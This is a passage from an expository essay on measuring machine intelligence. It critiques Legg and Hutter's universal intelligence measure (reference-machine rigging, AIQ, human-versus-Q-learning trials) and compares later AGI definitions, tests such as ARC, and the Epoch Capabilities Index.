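Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator program. A 100-bit translator would be negligible for a file as long as the one in the Hutter Prize, but in this formula program length is an exponent, so the same translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The third environment needs nine more bits on machine A than on machine B, so its weight on A is 1/512 of its weight on B.

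Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, a paper first printed in 2009, proved that the measure is unbiased only if one restricts the choice of reference machine. Hutter himself then helped to show how bad an unrestricted choice can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, rigged the measure against AIXI as follows:

1. Take an AIXI built for some ordinary reference machine and note its first action.
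2. Define an environment in which this first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever.
3. Choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and shares out the remaining 0.1% among all environments as before.

The result is still a legitimate version of the measure, because it gives every computable environment some weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

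A similar trick can give almost any agent a high score. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, one can define an environment that acts normally while the agent behaves that way but gives no reward after the first deviation. If this environment has nearly all the weight, doing nothing earns almost the highest possible score. An AIXI built with the same weights will also do nothing, unless it expects almost no reward that way. Because it never deviates, it never finds out whether deviating would really end its rewards. On an ordinary version of the measure, such an AIXI can score close to the minimum.

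A strange reference machine does only limited damage to a compressor, because the compressor receives the correct next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent lacks this protection because it observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter concluded that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory.

One reply is to insist on a simple, natural reference machine. Legg and Hutter had suggested this in 2007 and expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. But the rigged machines are not very complicated. The one with heaven and hell is an ordinary machine with a few added instructions. One could also require a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one. But by Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that makes AIXI follow a prescribed behaviour whenever the expected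 reward for doing so is above 0.001 needs only ten extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine. The translator in the other direction can also be short if the prescribed behaviour is simple. And someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid any choice by looking for a stable average over all machines, each weighted by how easily the others simulate it, and proved that no such average exists.

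Another reply is to let agents learn about the test beforehand. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, wrote that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score well on any reference machine if they could first train on sample environments. This is plausible, since AIXI would learn to change its first action after a few visits to hell. But training doesn't fix the measure, because a test that gives 99.9% of the marks for one action is a bad test even if a clever agent can learn to pass it.

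The survey itself gives another option, to measure an environment's complexity given some background knowledge *D*, such as Wikipedia. Environments that resemble our world would then have shorter programs and more weight. This would probably make the scores more useful to people, but it would make human knowledge part of the standard, which Legg and Hutter had wanted to avoid. The scores would also still depend on the reference machine, which one could rig in the same way even if it had access to Wikipedia.

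Although nobody would choose a rigged reference machine for a real test, two reasonable ones can also give different results, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Legg and Hutter had criticized other tests for not specifying which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. In their own measure, this depends on which reference machine, in effect which programming language, is chosen.

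In the survey, Legg and Hutter nevertheless gave universal intelligence a plain "yes" for being unbiased. They gave it the same mark in the companion paper from the same month, but admitted there that "we have not entirely removed the problem" and that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They should have marked it "debatable". One could say the same of "objective" and "fully defined", since the formula has no definite value until someone chooses a reference machine. With those three marks lowered, the measure would have eight full marks, one fewer than the C-Test.

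### The weight of simple environments

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, one may doubt that simple environments deserve so much weight, because a test for advanced machines should not consist mostly of trivial tasks. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet he thinks that the rest determine the score almost completely. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes a similar criticism.

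The objection is right about individual environments but less clearly so about their combined weight. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight but doubles the number of possible programs. Complex environments can therefore have considerable weight together, and how much again depends on the reference machine.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. The two economists welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments. But they consider "simplicity" a vague word and know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They add that machine learning researchers have practical reasons to prefer simple models, but that these reasons do not require the world to be simple.

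The charge of vagueness is weak against Legg and Hutter, who defined simplicity exactly, apart from the choice of machine, but the other charge is stronger. A high score means that an agent would do well if its environment were drawn from a distribution that favours short programs. Legg and Hutter's main argument for this distribution is that people generally consider Occam's razor rational. Some environments must get more weight than others, because infinitely many positive weights can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero. But the mathematics does not require them to shrink in order of program length.

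Dropping the weights would not help, because the formula could not rank agents without them. One agent would then count as better than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens in the set of all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, one environment leads up to that moment and then gives the first agent maximum reward forever and the second none, and another does the reverse.

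### AIQ

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). To avoid computing Kolmogorov complexity, they picked programs at random, one bit at a time. A given 10-bit program then turns up with probability 1/1,024, which is the weight it should have, so a plain average can estimate the agent's score. The agent gets one trial with each sampled program, and its total rewards are averaged. This saves a great deal of computation, since finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-Test had meant running more than two trillion programs.

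They used BF as their reference machine. BF is a tiny programming language with eight one-character commands that move along a tape, change the numbers on it, read, write and loop. They added a command that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round. The sign of all the rewards is reversed or kept according to one random bit, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) later showed more generally that certain symmetries in Kolmogorov complexity make the intelligence scores symmetric too.

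The researchers tested six agents, with 10,000 samples per test for all but the last, which was too slow. In trials of 100,000 rounds they finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

- Random, which ignores everything.
- Freq, which works out the average reward of each action and ignores the observations.
- Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation.
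- Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score. The results stayed much the same when the researchers changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation.

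The sample also partly answers Alexander. Slightly over 60% of the programs had more than ten symbols, and by about thirty symbols many environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. The shortest programs, with fewer than five symbols, were indeed dull.

The experiment shows that an ordinary computer can approximate the measure and produce a sensible ranking. It is weaker evidence that the measure captures intelligence. All the learning agents were general-purpose reinforcement learners, so the test did not check the claim that a specialist like Deep Blue would score low. The variations were all small changes to the same language. Legg and Veness called their result a single data point on the question of reference machines, though they were somewhat reassured that BF was the first and only one they had tried. AIQ also departs from the definition by discarding slow programs and replacing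 the limit on total reward with fixed-length trials.

### People against Q-learning

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a more thorough revision. Their "anytime" test is meant for any system, biological or artificial, however slow or fast. The examiner can stop it at any moment and get a rough score, which is more accurate the longer the test has run.

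To make this feasible with a small sample, they restricted the environments. Each environment has to react quickly to the agent's actions, distinguish between better and worse agents, and have balanced expected rewards so that scores from different environments can be combined fairly. The test adapts to the subject's level, so that a strong subject does not waste time on trivial tasks. Complex environments also count for more than in Legg and Hutter's formula, which partly answers the objection about simple ones.

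Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), supervised by Hernández-Orallo, set out to give people and Q-learning the same prototype tests and see whether the difference in their scores matched the real difference in intelligence. People did no better than Q-learning in the published experiments, which was an awkward result. Legg and Veness describe the environments as small networks of three, six or nine states with random connections. The rewarding and punishing places moved along a fixed random path, and the researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with the program gzip.

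The prototype failed by the thesis's own criterion, since nobody thinks a simple table of expected rewards is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness blamed the environments, suspecting that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also considered the design too different from universal intelligence for its failure to count against that measure.

Another explanation is that people really do score low on the measure. Legg and Hutter considered this in 2007, noting that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so people might not have much more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. If so, the trial worked as it should, but "universal intelligence" means something quite different from what most people mean by intelligence.

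The way the tests present their tasks may also have mattered. Legg and Hutter said of experiments with animals that when a test communicates only through rewards, the ability to solve a task is hard to separate from the ability to work out what the task is. A person may be good at solving tasks but slow to work out what they are when the screen shows nothing familiar. The AIQ results can't be used to choose between these explanations, because Legg and Veness tested only programs.

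## Batteries of human tasks and later definitions of AGI

Universal intelligence uses no human tasks, but most of the survey's remaining proposals judge a machine by what children, adults or animals can do. Legg and Hutter had serious doubts about this approach. Even so, later definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, have mostly followed it, including some that Legg helped to write.

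### Toddlers, small mammals and IQ tests

The HAL project, at the company Artificial Intelligence NV, proposed to grade a program's conversation with measures developed for children, such as vocabulary size, length of utterances and complexity of syntax. The program would get an age or level of maturity as well as a pass or fail in the Turing test. Legg and Hutter report that the HAL researchers considered the Turing test valid and thought the best way to work towards it was to retrace how children learn to talk.

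IBM's Joshua Blue project added tests of social behaviour, association and learning. Its first goal was a "toddler Turing test", in which the machine must pass for a young child, though IBM had not yet fully specified it. The company Adaptive AI aimed for the cognitive level of a small mammal, because even small mammals combine many of the abilities that human intelligence requires. Legg and Hutter thought this approach might help in developing moderate intelligence but did not know whether it would extend to higher levels. Adaptive AI had not published its tests, and Legg and Hutter did not rate them.

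The Turing Ratio, by Hassan Masum and two colleagues, makes programs compete at a broad range of tasks and games and rates them roughly as chess players are rated. In chess, a player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 200 points means about 76%. Such a scale has no top, and it needs no human judge.

Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed Psychometric AI and would call a machine intelligent if and only if it did very well on every recognised intelligence test for people. Their group worked on robots that could take the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. They later added tests of creativity and mechanical ability.

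Legg and Hutter's first objection was that nobody had said which tasks belong in such a collection or how much each should count. Masum and his colleagues admitted this was an open problem. Legg and Hutter thought it was a central problem in designing any intelligence test, so they called the Turing Ratio incomplete.

Their second objection was that IQ tests assume the subject is more than a set of routines for answering IQ questions. This assumption is safe for a person, or even an ape, but not for a computer. Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe had shown this in 2003 with a program of under a thousand lines that scored near the human average on several IQ tests and could do nothing else.

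This second objection fits awkwardly with Legg and Hutter's answer to Block, that they did not care how an agent succeeds. Sanghi and Dowe's program is a small bundle of tricks. By Legg and Hutter's standard, the problem is that the tricks cover so little, not that the program uses them, and an IQ test doesn't reveal how little they cover. So the second objection is a case of the first, because a selection of tasks that works well for people may leave out exactly the things a machine cannot do.

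### Levels of AGI

The term AGI caught on before anyone had agreed on a definition. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says he meant it as the name of a field. People soon began asking when AGI would arrive, so the term came to mean a kind of machine, and he thinks not defining it was perhaps a mistake.

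Legg was one of eight authors of *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind. It rates performance and generality separately. The lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, called it "a very practical, empirical definition" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
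| No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowd work by people |
| Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | Median of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

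Legg and Hutter expected Deep Blue to get a low universal intelligence score, but here it counts as a virtuoso narrow system. Because performance and generality are rated separately, nobody has to decide how much skill at chess should count towards general ability.

But someone still has to choose the tasks before a system can be placed in the general column. Morris and her colleagues did not choose them, arguing that nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. They called for a "living benchmark" to which researchers would keep adding tasks. Their reason for leaving the list open is sensible, but the benchmark resembles Smith's common pool of problems, which Legg and Hutter had criticized as not fully specified.

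### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did choose the tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. They compare AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. They took the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which most major IQ tests now draw. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

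| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

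This is Psychometric AI with explicit weights, and Hendrycks and his colleagues have an answer to each of the survey's objections. They base their choice of abilities on more than a century of research and weight them equally to reward breadth. They test many small abilities separately to guard against narrow routines, so that strength in one ability cannot mask weakness in another. They also describe types of task instead of publishing a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system with new questions.

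The answer about narrow routines is fairly good. A program like Sanghi and Dowe's would score almost nothing on recalling a film or keeping a beat. The appeal to psychology is weaker, because the theory describes which abilities go together in people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be hard to find in a healthy adult. A list of abilities that covers the differences between people well may still miss ways in which machines differ from each other and from us.

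The theory also doesn't say that the ten abilities should count equally. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the definition with a list of sixteen broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who co-wrote the definition. The definition leaves out six of them as physical or sensory. McGrew's list also treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, though newer versions of the theory split them. If the definition counted them as one and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%. This small difference would come entirely from how the abilities are grouped.

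In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) calls the definition a "flat checklist". A system that scores 90% on speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it cannot remember anything from one session to the next. Reynolds adds that many current models make up for poor memory by using very long inputs or looking things up.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a family of averages,

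$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where each *s* is the score for one ability, from 0 to 1. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With *p* = 1/2 weak abilities count for more, and the score falls to 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5's missing memory storage brings the total to zero. The proposal captures the idea that general intelligence requires some competence everywhere, but someone has to choose *p*, or a range of values for it, and the answer for GPT-5 can be almost anything up to 57%.

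*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for its tested methods and clear human standard, but notes that it does not specify whether prompted performance is enough. This matters because a prompt alone doubled GPT-4.5's score in the Turing test.

### Profiles and the search for failures

Burnell and colleagues, with Legg as last author, published Google DeepMind's own framework in March 2026, which also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

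The framework reports a profile of ten separate scores, one for each faculty, so it does not have to weight the faculties against each other. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education takes the same tests as the machine, under the same conditions. The machine's score in each faculty is the percentage of these adults it outperforms. Weights are still needed within each faculty to combine many tasks into one score.

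Burnell and his colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. Most people would fail this requirement. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. The real share is higher because the faculties are correlated.

The framework calls for private test questions in varied formats and an outside audit to keep systems from passing with memorised answers. The authors recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving the human participants the same tools. They admit that this makes some results hard to interpret, because answering a history question does not demonstrate a machine's memory if it can search the internet.

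The framework was mostly a plan when it was published. Its profiles describe hypothetical systems, and its authors saw large gaps in existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public hackathon to build the missing evaluations.

Legg's personal definition is simpler. By "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things that people can typically do. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. In the Google DeepMind interview he proposes a test in two stages:

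1. The machine attempts a large collection of tasks for which typical human performance is known. A single failure means it is not AGI.
2. If it passes, a team gets a month or two to find any cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot. The team may look inside the machine. If it finds nothing, the machine has, for practical purposes, passed.

Legg's reason for the second stage is nearly the objection he made in 2007, that a system might do everything on a given list and still fail at things almost anybody can do. Of all these proposals, his comes closest to answering the survey's objections. The list no longer has to be complete, because the team can add tasks to it, and a bundle of IQ-test routines would soon fail one of them. Weights don't matter, because one failure decides the result.

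But it does badly on some of the survey's other criteria. The result is a pass or fail, which Legg and Hutter criticized in the Turing test. The result also depends on how good the team is at finding failures and on someone's judgement of what people can typically do.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times interview, Legg thought this premature and kept to his estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's definition, which requires a machine to do most economically valuable cognitive work. That definition measures usefulness more than intelligence, so a machine could meet it while failing at tasks that nobody pays for. A machine could also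 meet Legg's definition without being good enough at any job to replace an expert.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject AGI as a goal. They ask whether people are truly general and call the concept of AGI flawed even in its most coherent form. Legg and Hutter, who suspected that human brains are quite specialised, would have agreed with part of this. Human tests are still useful even if people are not very general, because it is worth knowing whether a machine can do what people do.

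### Learning new skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) begins with Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet sees two ideas in it, skill at tasks and generality. He argues that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. A chess program's strength, for example, may reflect its programmers' abilities more than its own intelligence.

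He therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out his averages over tasks and ways of learning them, the central quantity is

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the solution requires a lot of information that the training examples did not contain. Chollet defines all three using the lengths of shortest programs, so his exact formula, like universal intelligence, cannot be computed.

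Universal intelligence also gives fast learners higher scores, because a slow learner misses rewards while it learns. Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter mainly about priors. Their formula scores an agent with the right knowledge built in as highly as one that works everything out immediately, while Chollet would give the second much more credit. He also gives up their aim of a universal test. He thinks that a test that compares machines fairly with people should use problems within the human range and assume only the basic knowledge that people share, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

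His own test, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The subject sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC was a static test in the survey's sense, since nothing the subject did changed the puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. This setup is very close to the 2007 framework of agent and environment, except that people designed the games to suit people, whereas universal intelligence covers every computable environment. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in the spring that even top models scored below 1%. That was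 before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the figure is weak evidence of how the best models perform now. The score also depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people, and a model can finish parts of a game and still score close to zero.

The generation of models that did well on most written exams did terribly on games that people can work out for themselves. This supports Legg and Hutter's view that dynamic tests measure something passive tests miss. It also suggests that success on a battery of known tasks may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

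### One number from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, by the research group Epoch AI, comes closer than these definitions to the single scale that Legg and Hutter wanted. No model has taken every benchmark, and a score of 60% on an easy one may mean less than 20% on a hard one. Epoch therefore estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

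$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% where its capability equals the difficulty. Benchmarks that share some models link those that share none, so an old model and a new one can appear on the same scale without having taken the same test.

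This is the chess formula with benchmarks in place of opponents, except for the scaling. Epoch AI has in effect built something like the Turing Ratio. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable.

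The index gets its weights from data, so a benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones affects the ranking far more than one on which every model scores 99%. This is better than weighting every benchmark equally, but it doesn't settle which tasks belong in the collection. The index can only include benchmarks that exist, and people have built many for coding and mathematics but few for learning over weeks or dealing with people. It also assumes that one number describes a model well enough. Legg now says of machine capability that "you can't just put it on a single dimension", which is striking because he co-authored universal intelligence, a measure that gives a single number, though the 2007 survey did allow a test to return a vector.

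### What later researchers took from Legg and Hutter

Later proposals resemble the ones the survey describes, which makes its influence easy to overstate. *A Definition of AGI* looks like Psychometric AI, but its method comes from psychology, which McGrew's involvement is enough to explain. The Epoch index resembles the Turing Ratio because both use a kind of curve that psychologists and chess federations have long used.

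Legg co-wrote both *Levels of AGI* and the 2026 framework, which links them to the 2007 paper but does not show that they share its ideas. Burnell and his colleagues do not mention universal intelligence when they discuss how to define AGI. Their appendix lists learning from rewards, the format of the entire 2007 measure, as one of six kinds of learning. They do thank Hernández-Orallo, who designed the C-Test, for his comments.

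Other researchers have demonstrably used the one-sentence definition and the formula. Chollet took the definition from *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, and AIQ and related tests build on the formula, which the companion paper sets out in full. The survey's twelve criteria and ratings play no visible role in any of the later definitions. The companion paper also contains them, so even a researcher who had learned from them would probably cite that paper rather than the survey.

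The formula has recently come back into use at Google DeepMind, for machines beyond human level. Human baselines are of little help there, and Legg said in the 2025 interview that every definition of superintelligence he had tried had some significant problem. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose fourteen authors include Legg and Hutter, informally describes superintelligence as greater cognitive ability than that of large organisations of people. For its scale, the report uses the "Legg-Hutter score", with the theoretical ideal of universal AI at the top. The score defines a direction in which machines can improve, but nobody can compute it, so it can't be used to measure how far any actual machine has come.
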